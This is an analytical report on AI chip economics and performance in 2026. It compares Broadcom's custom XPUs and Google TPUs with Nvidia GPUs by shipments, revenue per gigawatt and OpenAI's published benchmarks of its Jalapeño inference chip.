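Broadcom's figures understate the total for custom chips because they leave out several of them. The largest omission is Amazon's Trainium line, which its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs with help from the chip-design companies Marvell and Alchip. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had received by early 2026 amount to about 930,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon pays only about $4,000 for each chip, or $5.6 billion in total, so they would barely affect a comparison of revenue. Epoch's model doesn't yet include Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025.

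Google also buys from other suppliers, including MediaTek for the TPU 8t. Tan said on the call that Broadcom shipped the 8i first, even though work on the 8t began earlier. Once the 8t ships in volume, Broadcom's accounts will omit a growing share of Google's own capacity. Marvell also has a deal with Google. Castellano (2026) reports in *Data Center AI Chips Could Change the Winners* that the deal ties warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, to revenue from custom chips.

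Epoch counts neither Microsoft's Maia accelerator nor Meta's MTIA, which Broadcom supplies. Epoch judges that the designers it covers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, so including Maia wouldn't yet change the totals much. Huawei's Ascend chips fall outside both of Strainer's categories. Huawei designs them and sells them to others, as Nvidia does, but they aren't usually called GPUs.

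One clue to how much capacity the missing chips add comes from Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business. He told investors in September 2026 that Google's TPU business was twice the size of the nearest rival hyperscaler's, as ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reported. The rival is presumably Amazon. Kurian was talking about sales, and he had an interest in making the gap sound wide. If the same ratio held for new capacity, Amazon would add about 1 million H100-equivalents a quarter, compared with 2 million from TPUs. Broadcom's other XPUs might add another half a million, if they cost as much per unit of capacity as TPUs do.

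That would make 3.5 million H100-equivalents of custom chips, just below the bottom of the range for Nvidia. The custom-chip count is probably too high, and the GPU total excludes AMD. Still, the comparison shows that near-parity in newly shipped capacity is possible for that quarter, which can't be inferred from the revenue figures.

### Forecasts of chip shipments

Several forecasters expect custom chips to overtake GPUs in units shipped. The boldest forecast, Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027*, predicts that worldwide shipments of custom AI server chips will pass 15 million in 2028 and exceed those of data-centre GPUs. Its total covers every supplier, including Amazon's and Google's partners. In a unit count, a cheap inference chip counts as much as the largest GPU, and it takes nearly four Trainium2s to match the peak rate of one GB300. GPUs could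 therefore still supply most of the capacity in the year that custom chips outnumber them.

For TPUs alone, the forecasts are far apart:

- Duprey (2026), in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*, reports a forecast that implies a starting point of about 2.9 million chips a year.
- An industry expert quoted in Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025* expected Google to deploy 2–3 million TPUs in 2026 and 3–4 million in 2027.

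The two figures may differ partly because Duprey's is for volume and could include TPUs that other companies install, whereas the Third Bridge expert was talking about Google's deployments. Broadcom's summer shipments of roughly 800,000 a quarter equal 3.2 million a year, which is already above the expert's range for 2026 and within the range for 2027. To reach 8.8 million, Google's suppliers would have to average 2.2 million a quarter through 2027, nearly three times Broadcom's summer rate.

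Castellano also objects to counting accelerators because custom chips carry fewer stacks of memory than GPUs. In his model, doubling the number of custom chips and giving each one more memory would raise HBM demand by about 20%. If so, custom chips now account for at most a fifth of HBM demand. That's lower than their share of computing capacity in the estimates above, and it fits poorly with Ironwood, which has about as much memory as a B200. Custom chips vary a lot, so an average for all of them may not describe any of the important ones.

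### The exchange over dollars per gigawatt

AI companies now announce their plans in gigawatts, so investors want to know how much revenue each gigawatt brings. Broadcom's September call included two figures for this, one about twice the other.

Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the deployments that Tan described and got roughly 10 gigawatts for fiscal 2027 and 20 for fiscal 2028. Broadcom expects AI revenue of $115 billion and $230 billion in those years, or about $11.5 billion per gigawatt in each. Rasgon put the figure at $11–12 billion per gigawatt, remarked that a competitor had suggested "something like [40]", and asked whether the lower figure was the right one for Broadcom.

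The brackets are in StatementDog's transcript and mark a number the transcriber wasn't sure of. Rasgon didn't name the competitor or the unit, but from the context he almost certainly meant Nvidia and $40 billion.

Tan said customers wanted 30 gigawatts over the two years, but Broadcom had conservatively assumed "somewhat less" because some of the data centres might not be ready. He didn't dispute the $11–12 billion. He told Rasgon "you made my point exactly", taking the gap between Broadcom's figure and the competitor's as support for his claim that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU.

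Near the end of the call, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how revenue per gigawatt would change with later generations of XPU. Tan now put Broadcom's content at $20–30 billion per gigawatt and expected it to hold steady. He reasoned that each new chip costs more but also draws more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. Nobody on the call asked him to reconcile this with his earlier answer.

The revenue per gigawatt and the revenue forecast can't both apply to the full 30 gigawatts. At $20–30 billion per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would bring in $600–900 billion, but Broadcom forecast $345 billion. Delays could account for the difference only if Broadcom expects to ship enough for just 12 to 17 gigawatts over the two years. That is about half of what customers want, or less, so "somewhat less" than 30 would be an odd description of it.

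The figures more likely differ because one covers chips alone and the other covers complete racks. *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025) reports that Anthropic ordered complete Ironwood racks for $10 billion and then $11 billion more. It also reports that Google plans for more than a million TPUs and over a gigawatt of new capacity in 2026. A million Ironwoods at Epoch's price would cost $12 billion, almost exactly Rasgon's figure per gigawatt. If Anthropic's $21 billion pays for the one gigawatt of Ironwood that Broadcom is deploying for it in 2026, racks cost $21 billion per gigawatt, within Tan's range.

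This works well for 2026 but less well for the forecast. Tan expects Anthropic to take another 15 gigawatts over the following two years. At the rack price, those would account for $315 billion of the $345 billion, leaving only $30 billion for Google, OpenAI and Meta. So Broadcom must be planning to sell mostly chips rather than full racks, expecting long delays, or both.

Part of the discrepancy may also arise because "gigawatt" can refer to the power of the chips alone or of the whole site. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a data centre draws about twice the rated maximum power of its AI chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need power. An Ironwood that costs $12,000 and draws 600 watts works out at $20 billion per gigawatt of chip power, close to Tan's range, or $10 billion per gigawatt of site power, close to Rasgon's figure. Tan may have meant chip power, since he reasoned from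 the power of each chip, but he didn't specify.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia's $40 billion is per gigawatt of chip power or per gigawatt for a whole site. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's revenue from a GB200, the earlier version of Blackwell, is $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. At 1,000 watts each, that is $33–42 billion per gigawatt of chip power and about half as much per gigawatt for a whole site, before networking. So $40 billion is believable for chip power but high for a whole site, unless it refers to the more expensive Rubin. It would also cover more equipment than Broadcom's figure, because Nvidia sells its own CPUs and networking alongside its GPUs. Tan said Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply the ordinary system memory in an AI server, which its customers have to find themselves.

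### The summer's sales in gigawatts

The choice of conversion has a large effect on how the two companies compare. The table divides Broadcom's AI revenue ($16.7 billion) and Nvidia's data-centre revenue ($89.0 billion) by several possible values:

| Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt | Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt | Broadcom's sales | Nvidia's sales | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | $40 billion | 1.5 GW | 2.2 GW | 1.5-fold |
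| $20 billion | $40 billion | 0.8 GW | 2.2 GW | 2.7-fold |
| $30 billion | $40 billion | 0.6 GW | 2.2 GW | 4.0-fold |
| $11.5 billion | $30 billion | 1.5 GW | 3.0 GW | 2.0-fold |

Using all of Nvidia's revenue instead of only its data-centre revenue would raise the estimate from 2.2 gigawatts to 2.4. The last row covers the possibility that the $40 billion figure is for Rubin, which contributed nothing to this quarter's sales.

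The calculation assumes that every dollar went into new capacity and that both companies define a gigawatt the same way. It also counts all of Broadcom's AI revenue as revenue from XPU systems, although some of its switches connect GPUs. The first row favours custom chips most and is probably the least sound, because it may combine a figure for chips in a whole data centre with one for complete systems per gigawatt of chip power.

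Counting chips avoids the dispute over dollars but relies on Epoch's estimates. If a gigawatt runs about a million TPUs, 800,000 need 0.8 gigawatts. Using the 600-watt rating and doubling it for overhead gives nearly 1.0. Adding Broadcom's other XPUs in proportion to revenue brings the total to between 1.0 and 1.2 gigawatts, which is less than Rasgon's figure implies and more than Tan's. With the same doubling for overhead, 1.5 to 2.0 million Blackwell GPUs rated at 1,000 watts need about 3 to 4 gigawatts. Nvidia's lead would then be between 2.4-fold and fourfold.

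That is wider than its lead in computing capacity, because on these ratings an Ironwood performs more 8-bit operations per watt than a Blackwell GPU. If an Ironwood draws closer to 1,000 watts instead of the 600 used here, most of the difference disappears.

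## OpenAI's benchmark tests of Jalapeño

One Broadcom XPU, Jalapeño, has measured results as well as peak ratings. OpenAI published them on 25 August 2026, the day its engineers presented the chip at the Hot Chips conference. It reported that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems and had 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency. Eight days later, Tan cited the chip when he told analysts that custom designs outperform GPUs.

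### The chip

A Jalapeño package joins one large compute die to six stacks of HBM4. The die uses N3P, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. OpenAI rates the package at 700 watts, but its sustained power draw never exceeded 550 watts in the tests.

ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists the specifications that OpenAI presented. The table compares them with those of the GB300 and Rubin. The GB300 figures come mostly from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Shan and colleagues give the power and arithmetic rate of each Rubin compute die, and the table doubles them because a package holds two dies. Rubin's memory figures come from Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*.

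| Per package | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power (watts) | 700 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 |
| 4-bit operations per second (quadrillion) | 13.4 | 15 | 35 |
| Memory (GB) | 232 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 15.4 | 8 | 22 |
| 4-bit operations per second, per kilowatt (quadrillion) | 19 | 11 | 15–19 |
| Memory bandwidth per kilowatt (TB/s) | 22 | 6 | 10–12 |

Jalapeño has the lowest arithmetic rate and the least memory per package of the three. Per kilowatt, it matches the most efficient version of Rubin in arithmetic and has nearly twice the memory bandwidth. The extra bandwidth helps most with text generation, where bandwidth is usually the limit. Jalapeño's arithmetic efficiency depends on using 4-bit numbers, because its 8-bit rate is a quarter as high. OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, the two larger models in its tests, in a 4-bit format that suits the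 chip.

Bandwidth sets only a ceiling on speed. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up half a terabyte, so 128 Jalapeños, with a combined bandwidth of more than a petabyte per second, could read the whole model over 2,000 times a second. OpenAI acknowledged at Hot Chips that real token rates fall well below the bandwidth ceiling. Cores spend time waiting for data, for each other and for the next routine to start.

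These waits matter more as a system gets faster. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each adds a fixed delay of 10 microseconds. The delays total 0.6 milliseconds per token, which is 10% of the time if a token takes 6 milliseconds but more than 40% if it takes 1.4 milliseconds.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño to shorten the waits. Besides separate memory for each of its 64 core slices, the chip has a dedicated network for the exchanges between cores that language models need most often. Its cores also work out of order, so they can run any instruction whose data has arrived. According to Shan and colleagues, other accelerators mostly rely on software to copy data into local memory at set times. Jalapeño's cores instead use a cache and depend on prefetching, which means requesting data before they need it. Prefetching is harder to predict, so finding the fastest version of a routine takes a lot of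 trial and error. OpenAI uses Codex, its coding system, for much of that search.

### One pool of chips for both stages

Operators of GPU systems often assign prefill and decode to separate groups of chips so that each group can run with settings that suit its job. OpenAI runs both on the same Jalapeños because the balance between the two stages changes during the day.

Suppose an operator assigns 60 of 100 chips to prefill and 40 to decode. If longer prompts raise prefill to 75% of the work, the prefill group can handle only four-fifths of the requests that all 100 chips could serve if they shared both stages, and half of the decode chips sit idle. Splitting the stages also requires sending each user's key-value cache across the network.

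Shan and colleagues think separate groups can still perform better when demand is large and predictable. The benchmark OpenAI used has a nearly fixed ratio of prompt to answer, so it doesn't measure the benefit of Jalapeño's ability to adapt to a changing mix. A production service might benefit more from that flexibility.

A rack holds 128 Jalapeños, and a second rack beside it holds the host CPUs. Each Jalapeño can exchange 600 gigabytes per second with others in its rack and 200 gigabytes per second with those elsewhere in a group of up to 2,048. The two racks draw about 160 kilowatts, while the Jalapeños have a combined rating of 90 kilowatts, so a comparison that counts only the Jalapeños' power leaves out more than 40% of the electricity the system needs.

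### How to read the curves

OpenAI measured Jalapeño with InferenceX, a benchmark suite from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the suite's first version, then called InferenceMAX, as an open-source benchmark that runs continuously on hundreds of chips with widely used serving software. OpenAI chose a test in which each request has a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

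InferenceX plots a curve for each system. The horizontal axis shows how many tokens per second one user receives, and the vertical axis shows the system's total output, here per kilowatt. Each point represents running the model with a certain number of users and chips. Adding users usually moves the point up and to the left. The curve, called a Pareto frontier, includes only the points for which no other setting is better on one axis without being worse on the other.

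The vertical gap between the curves at a speed users will accept shows how much more work one system does at that speed. The horizontal gap at a chosen output shows how much faster one system answers at the same efficiency. These gaps vary along the curves, so a single ratio applies at only one point.

OpenAI summarised its curves in three ways:

- Peak throughput compares the highest point of each curve, even if users get different speeds there.
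- Lowest latency compares the fastest points, where throughput is poor.
- Matched throughput compares output at the fastest speed the Nvidia system reached.

Jalapeño can't deliver its best throughput and its best latency at once, so the headline ranges of 1.5–1.9 and 1.7–3.6 describe different settings.

### Results per kilowatt and per chip

OpenAI tested its own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek's R1 with 670 billion weights, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with a trillion. It took the Nvidia results from InferenceX's July 2026 curves. To get output per kilowatt, it divided by each chip's rated power, using 1,200 watts for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by the same ratings converts the results back to output per chip:

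| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño | 85,448 | 19,641 | 18,195 |
| Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Nvidia | 44,960 | 11,781 | 11,862 |
| Peak tokens per second per chip, Jalapeño | 59,800 | 13,700 | 12,700 |
| Peak tokens per second per chip, Nvidia | 54,000 | 16,500 | 16,600 |
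| Shortest time for a complete request, Jalapeño (seconds) | 1.03 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Shortest time for a complete request, Nvidia (seconds) | 1.80 | 5.99 | 5.31 |
| Fastest generation for one user, Jalapeño (tokens per second) | 1,459 | 700 | 694 |
| Fastest generation for one user, Nvidia (tokens per second) | 535 | 169 | 182 |

The throughput rows count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens, so about eight-ninths of the total is text the model read.

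On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced 1.7 times as much as the GB300 per kilowatt. But a GB300 has twice the rated power, and the order reverses per chip:

$$19{,}641 \times 0.7 = 13{,}749 \qquad 11{,}781 \times 1.4 = 16{,}493$$

The GB300 is therefore 20% ahead per chip on DeepSeek R1 and 30% ahead on Kimi. On GPT-OSS, OpenAI published a comparison only with the older GB200, and Jalapeño was ahead per chip as well, by 11%. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* therefore overstates the results when it describes the GB300 as the more powerful chip in all tests. It also calls the choice of a per-kilowatt measure partly cherry-picking.

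Output per kilowatt is the right measure for an operator with a fixed power supply and enough chips, while output per chip matters more if chips are scarce and power isn't. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space, which makes its choice of output per kilowatt reasonable. Nvidia promotes the same measure. At the Computex trade show in 2026, Huang said that for an operator with one gigawatt, "throughput per watt is revenue".

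The GB300's lead per chip also disappears when users need fast answers. Its fastest speed on DeepSeek R1 is 169 tokens per second for each user, and at that speed its total output falls to 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, 1% of its peak. At the same speed, Jalapeño produces 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt, which is 62% of its own peak and more than the GB300's peak. That is 104 times the GB300's output per kilowatt at that speed, and Jalapeño's output per chip is 52 times as high.

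The 104-fold ratio is real, but it reflects the GB300's limit more than a typical workload. The GB300 took 5.99 seconds to complete one request of about 9,000 tokens, or around 1,500 tokens per second. At 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, that rate requires nearly 13 kilowatts, so some eight or nine GPUs were serving a single user, which few operators would choose to do.

Results from the middle of the curve are more useful. Shan and colleagues report a more than ninefold lead for Jalapeño over the next best chip on Kimi when each user gets 100 tokens per second. OpenAI's ratios for the same model range from 1.5 at peak throughput to 56 at the GB300's fastest speed. Jalapeño's advantage is modest for bulk work and very large for fast responses, as its design would suggest.

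Newer memory accounts for some of Jalapeño's speed advantage. Jalapeño has almost twice the GB300's memory bandwidth per chip, but it generated tokens for a single user about four times as fast on the two larger models. Shorter delays probably explain part of the difference, and splitting the model over more chips may explain some too, since the team went from 8-chip to 32-chip configurations in eight days.

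### Speculative decoding

In OpenAI's main comparisons, the large model produced one token at a time on both Jalapeño and the Nvidia systems. This simplifies the test, but many operators run Nvidia systems with multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding. The version OpenAI described produces up to eight tokens from one pass of the large model.

OpenAI also compared the chips on DeepSeek R1 with multi-token prediction turned on for the GB300 but not for Jalapeño. Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt shrank from 1.7-fold to 1.5-fold, and its latency advantage shrank from 3.6-fold to 2.2-fold. The smaller ratios are a fairer guide to what a buyer would notice, because operators use multi-token prediction on the GB300.

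The same test gives a rough estimate of the effect of multi-token prediction, which raised the GB300's peak output by about a tenth and cut its shortest response time by about 40%, to roughly 3.6 seconds. At that response time, one user gets nearly 300 tokens per second instead of 169. The 104-fold ratio at 169 tokens per second would therefore have been much smaller if the GB300 had used the technique.

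OpenAI expects the technique to speed up Jalapeño too, making responses three to five times faster at the same efficiency. The GB300's smaller gain is a reason for some caution about that forecast, although it applies to the fastest setting rather than to equal efficiency.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe another way to speed up GPUs with software. TileRT compiles the whole token-generation process into one continuously running GPU program, which avoids many of the delays that Jalapeño's designers targeted. On GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion weights, it reached up to 500 tokens per second per user on a single server of Nvidia B200s. OpenAI's tests used a different model and precision, so the result isn't directly comparable with Jalapeño's 700. But it shows that much of a GPU's latency comes from software, so better software may remove it.

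### What SemiAnalysis checked

SemiAnalysis gave OpenAI's results some outside support. OpenAI invited Shan and colleagues to its labs to inspect the chip and benchmark it with InferenceX. They watched the runs with OpenAI's engineers and confirmed that Jalapeño scored about as well as Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The accuracy check matters because a system can run faster by calculating less precisely, but then make more mistakes.

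They concluded that Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several leading open models. Their main chart avoids one weakness of OpenAI's figures because it divides output by all the electricity a site needs, including cooling and host computers, rather than by the chips' power ratings. Jalapeño still beat its rivals on this measure, even though it produced one token at a time and they used multi-token prediction.

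The finding covers only the chips SemiAnalysis was "able to test." Nvidia hadn't let it test Rubin and publish the results. A month earlier, Ibarra and colleagues were still waiting for Google to submit results for Ironwood, so the finding may not cover recent TPUs either.

The test was not fully independent. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and they didn't run the whole InferenceX suite themselves. TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* also stresses that the results are OpenAI's own. Watching the runs makes invented results very unlikely, but it does less to rule out a flattering choice of models and settings.

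Shan and colleagues also point out that the test is easy to tune for. Each request stands alone, with one prompt of fixed length and one answer. In a long coding session, an AI agent sends many requests that share earlier text, so the system has to store, find and move large caches. SemiAnalysis created the AgentX benchmark for this kind of work, but Shan and colleagues had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño. They add that Nvidia and AMD had already published results for newer and larger models.

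Some of the tests' limitations worked against Jalapeño. OpenAI used A0 silicon, the first version back from the factory, only about three months after the team began running software on it. A revised version, B0, should deliver roughly 25% more performance per watt. The software was also improving quickly, and throughput at some speeds more than doubled in under two weeks.

### Why Vera Rubin is the fairer rival

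Shan and colleagues consider Jalapeño's win over Blackwell less significant than it seems, because they would expect a chip with HBM4 and a newer manufacturing process to win. Rubin also has HBM4, and its complete design went to the factory in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño's. Vera Rubin systems were already reaching customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. OpenAI plans to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of the year, but most of the output is currently scheduled for late 2027.

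The public Vera Rubin results for that comparison came from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia systems. In July, it ran DeepSeek R1 on a Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, and reported 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as on a GB200 rack. Ibarra and colleagues found that the tenfold gain is relative to GB200 results from 2025, when the software for GB200's Blackwell GPUs was immature, and applies at about 150 tokens per second per user.

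Shan and colleagues instead give Vera Rubin a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt over the GB200, citing the article by Ibarra and colleagues. That article's introduction also describes the figure as a gain over the GB200 "today", but its detailed analysis describes it as a gain over the newer GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user. The GB200 can't reach that speed, so the detailed analysis is more likely to be right.

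Even against the GB300, 5.4 is an extreme value, and Rubin's advantage for bulk work is closer to twofold. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's lead at about twofold up to 100 tokens per second per user and about fourfold near 200. At 300, the GB300 is at the end of its curve and produces little, much as it did in OpenAI's 104-fold comparison.

Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño's August results with CoreWeave's July results for Rubin. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even without multi-token prediction, which Rubin used. They consider the comparison valid because both systems were at an early stage. They found the two nearly equal on output per dollar.

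For bulk work, the published ratios suggest that Jalapeño and Rubin are closer. With multi-token prediction on the Nvidia side, Jalapeño had a 1.5-fold lead over the GB300 at peak throughput, and Rubin had about a twofold lead. This indirect comparison would put Rubin about a third ahead of Jalapeño. The B0 version's expected improvement would raise Jalapeño's ratio to about 1.9 and nearly close the gap.

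That calculation is weaker evidence than a direct comparison because OpenAI's ratio uses chip power and counts prompt tokens, while Ibarra and colleagues use all of a site's power and count only output tokens. But the direct comparison also has problems, because CoreWeave's test used a pre-production rack and SemiAnalysis hadn't verified the results. The evidence from August suggests that Jalapeño and Rubin perform roughly equally per unit of power for bulk work, and that Jalapeño is probably ahead when users need very fast responses.

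Rubin should be well ahead of Jalapeño per package in bulk work. It has 2.6 times the peak 4-bit rate and over 40% more bandwidth, though it needs about three times the power.

### Nvidia's reply

Asked about Jalapeño on Nvidia's August earnings call, Huang didn't dispute OpenAI's numbers. He said Nvidia was building something completely different, a platform that covers the whole life cycle of AI and runs in any cloud, according to the Chinese news report *黄仁勋回应OpenAI自研芯片* (凤凰网, 2026). The distinction is fair because Jalapeño can't train new models and other companies can't buy it. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told Axios that OpenAI needs so many of the chips itself that he couldn't imagine when it might sell them (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). In late September, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*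 (Roach, 2026) reported that OpenAI had left open the possibility of selling them. Huang's answer explains why customers would still buy GPUs, but it doesn't show that GPUs run a finished model more efficiently.

Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin achieved up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model than R1. AgentX replays recorded coding sessions, including their growing contexts and tool calls, and inputs can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. AgentX is closer to the work AI companies now sell than a single 8,000-token prompt is.

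Nvidia took these measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis hadn't finished reviewing them. The "up to" figure is the largest gap along the curve. Rubin's bandwidth and peak arithmetic per kilowatt are at most about twice the GB300's, so a thirtyfold gain must come mainly from other causes, such as software, cache storage or a setting in which the GB300 performs unusually badly. The thirtyfold figure warrants the same caution as OpenAI's 104-fold result.

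Nvidia's result doesn't show how Rubin compares with Jalapeño either. Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 comes from tests with short, separate requests and might differ on AgentX. Long contexts could favor Jalapeño's high bandwidth or expose weaknesses in its software, which has had little time to mature. A direct comparison would require running Rubin and Jalapeño on AgentX with the same model.

### Tan's three statements

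According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), Tan told analysts that Jalapeño outperforms "Grace Blackwell Ultra", the GB300. Webull gives the full list of measures as "performance per watt, latency, throughput, and power". OpenAI's results support him on performance per watt and latency, and Jalapeño's power rating is half the GB300's. His throughput claim is true per kilowatt, but at peak output the GB300 has higher throughput per chip on both models that OpenAI compared.

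He then called Jalapeño "comparable to Vera Rubin GPUs in running OpenAI workloads". (StatementDog's transcript garbles "Vera Rubin" as "very robust".) SemiAnalysis's comparison makes this plausible per unit of power, but it used DeepSeek R1 rather than an OpenAI workload. OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage grew in internal tests on its own frontier models, but it didn't publish figures or name Vera Rubin as the comparison. Outsiders therefore can't check Tan's claim as worded.

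If Jalapeño is only comparable to Vera Rubin, even on the work OpenAI designed it for, that undermines Tan's general claim that co-designed chips "will outperform any GPU".

Jalapeño's benchmark results are also poor evidence for designing a chip around one company's models, because OpenAI didn't design Jalapeño for any of the three models tested. The results do support designing a chip for inference in general, with fast memory and low latency. Nvidia or another GPU maker could adopt some of those features and sell the resulting chips to any customer.

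Other custom programmes have been less successful. Shan and colleagues say that first-generation chips usually aren't competitive, and that the efforts of Microsoft and of Meta, a Broadcom customer, have struggled to make progress despite starting much earlier. Co-developing a chip can produce a better one than the previous generation of GPUs, but the result depends on the team, the timing and the software, which Tan's rule doesn't account for.

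## Google's TPU 8i against Nvidia's Vera Rubin

On the September call, Tan told analysts that in performance Google's TPU 8i, which had barely begun to ship, "is comparable, if not surpasses the Vera Rubin GPU", according to StatementDog. CRN reported the same claim. Tan offered no test results. He said that the 8i has more memory and bandwidth than Ironwood and that both chips are for inference, but neither point is a comparison with Nvidia's chips. He also didn't say whether he meant performance per chip, per watt or per dollar, and the result could differ for each.

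### Specifications per chip

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, by two Google Cloud employees (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), lists the main specifications of the 8i and 8t, and Tom's Hardware lists them alongside Rubin's. The speed of the links between chips comes from *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) for the 8i and from NVIDIA (2026) for Rubin. The 8-bit rates for the 8i and 8t are estimates based on Google's statement that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the 8t's speed, and on the assumption that the same is true of the 8i.

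| Per chip | Ironwood | TPU 8i | TPU 8t | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (GB) | 192 | 288 | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 7.4 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 22 |
| 8-bit operations per second (quadrillion) | 4.6 | about 5 | about 6.3 | not given |
| 4-bit operations per second (quadrillion) | no native support | 10.1 | 12.6 | 35 |
| Rated power (watts) | about 600 | not given | not given | 1,800–2,300 |
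| Link bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Chips on one fast network | 9,216 | 1,152 | 9,600 | 72 |

A single Rubin chip is much faster than a single 8i. It has the same amount of memory but reads it 2.6 times as fast, and it does 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast. For the earlier example of a model with 100 gigabytes of weights, memory bandwidth would limit one 8i to 86 tokens per second for one user and one Rubin to 220.

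On paper, the 8i looks more like Nvidia's previous generation than Vera Rubin. A GB300 has the same amount of memory, slightly less bandwidth and a 4-bit rate about 50% higher. The main reason is that Google stayed with HBM3E while Nvidia moved to HBM4. Tom's Hardware interprets Google's choice as a deliberate trade-off for lower cost and better manufacturing yield.

The 8i has more memory bandwidth than the 8t because it has more stacks of HBM, each about as fast as those on the 8t. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the 8i has eight stacks and the 8t has six.

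Google also tripled the 8i's SRAM, the very fast memory on the processor, to 384 megabytes. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that this lets the chip keep more of the key-value cache close to the arithmetic units. At the cache size Patel and Singh calculate for Llama 3 70B, though, 384 megabytes would hold only about 1,200 tokens of one conversation. Longer conversations would need many chips sharing the cache, or a model with a much smaller cache.

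### Why 4-bit and 8-bit rates don't compare directly

Circuits that multiply 4-bit numbers are smaller than those that multiply 8-bit numbers, so a chip can have more of them. But 4-bit numbers are less precise, because they can have only 16 values instead of 256. Some models lose little quality at the lower precision, but Ibarra and colleagues report a loss of quality when Nvidia's GPUs run models in 4-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic.

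Google's own comparison of its chips shows how much the format matters. Creative Strategies' *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck* describes a slide on which the 4-bit rate of a whole pod, Google's term for a group of TPUs on one fast network, rises from 42.5 exaflops for Ironwood to 121 for the 8t. An exaflop is a quintillion operations per second, and the increase is 2.8-fold. But 42.5 exaflops is exactly what 9,216 Ironwoods achieve in 8-bit arithmetic:

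$$9{,}216 \times 4.614\ \text{petaflops} = 42.5\ \text{exaflops}$$

Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic units, so it gains no arithmetic speed from a 4-bit model. The slide is a fair guide for models that work well in 4-bit, but at 8-bit precision the 8t pod reaches only about 60 exaflops, 1.4 times as much as Ironwood.

No standard ratio converts 4-bit speeds to 8-bit speeds either. The 8t is twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, the GB300 about three times and Jalapeño four times. Halving every 4-bit speed would therefore favour some chips over others.

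### How a weaker chip can belong to a stronger system

Large models run on many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends every token to whichever chips hold the experts chosen for it. This exchange can take up much of the running time unless those chips are on one fast network.

Nvidia's NVLink network connects the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack. Larger groups have to use InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks. Google connects up to 1,152 TPU 8i chips in a pod, of which up to 1,024 are active. An 8i pod therefore has about 4 times the 4-bit compute rate, 5.6 times the memory bandwidth and 14 times the memory of a Vera Rubin rack.

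Those totals come from 14 times as many active chips, so they don't make the pod better value. About 250 TPU 8i chips would match one Rubin rack in arithmetic, and about 185 would match it in bandwidth. The larger network lets an operator spread one model across several hundred chips before traffic has to cross a slower network, so that each chip reads only a small part of the weights for every token.

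Spreading a model across more chips also adds delay, because messages may pass through several chips. Ironwood's network is a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway round each ring, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. For the 8i, Google replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly. Four chips form a board, eight fully connected boards form a group, and optical switches connect 36 groups, with a longest route of seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi report that this cuts latency by up to 50% for communication-heavy work. They also describe a new on-chip engine that combines results from different cores with a fifth of the previous delay.

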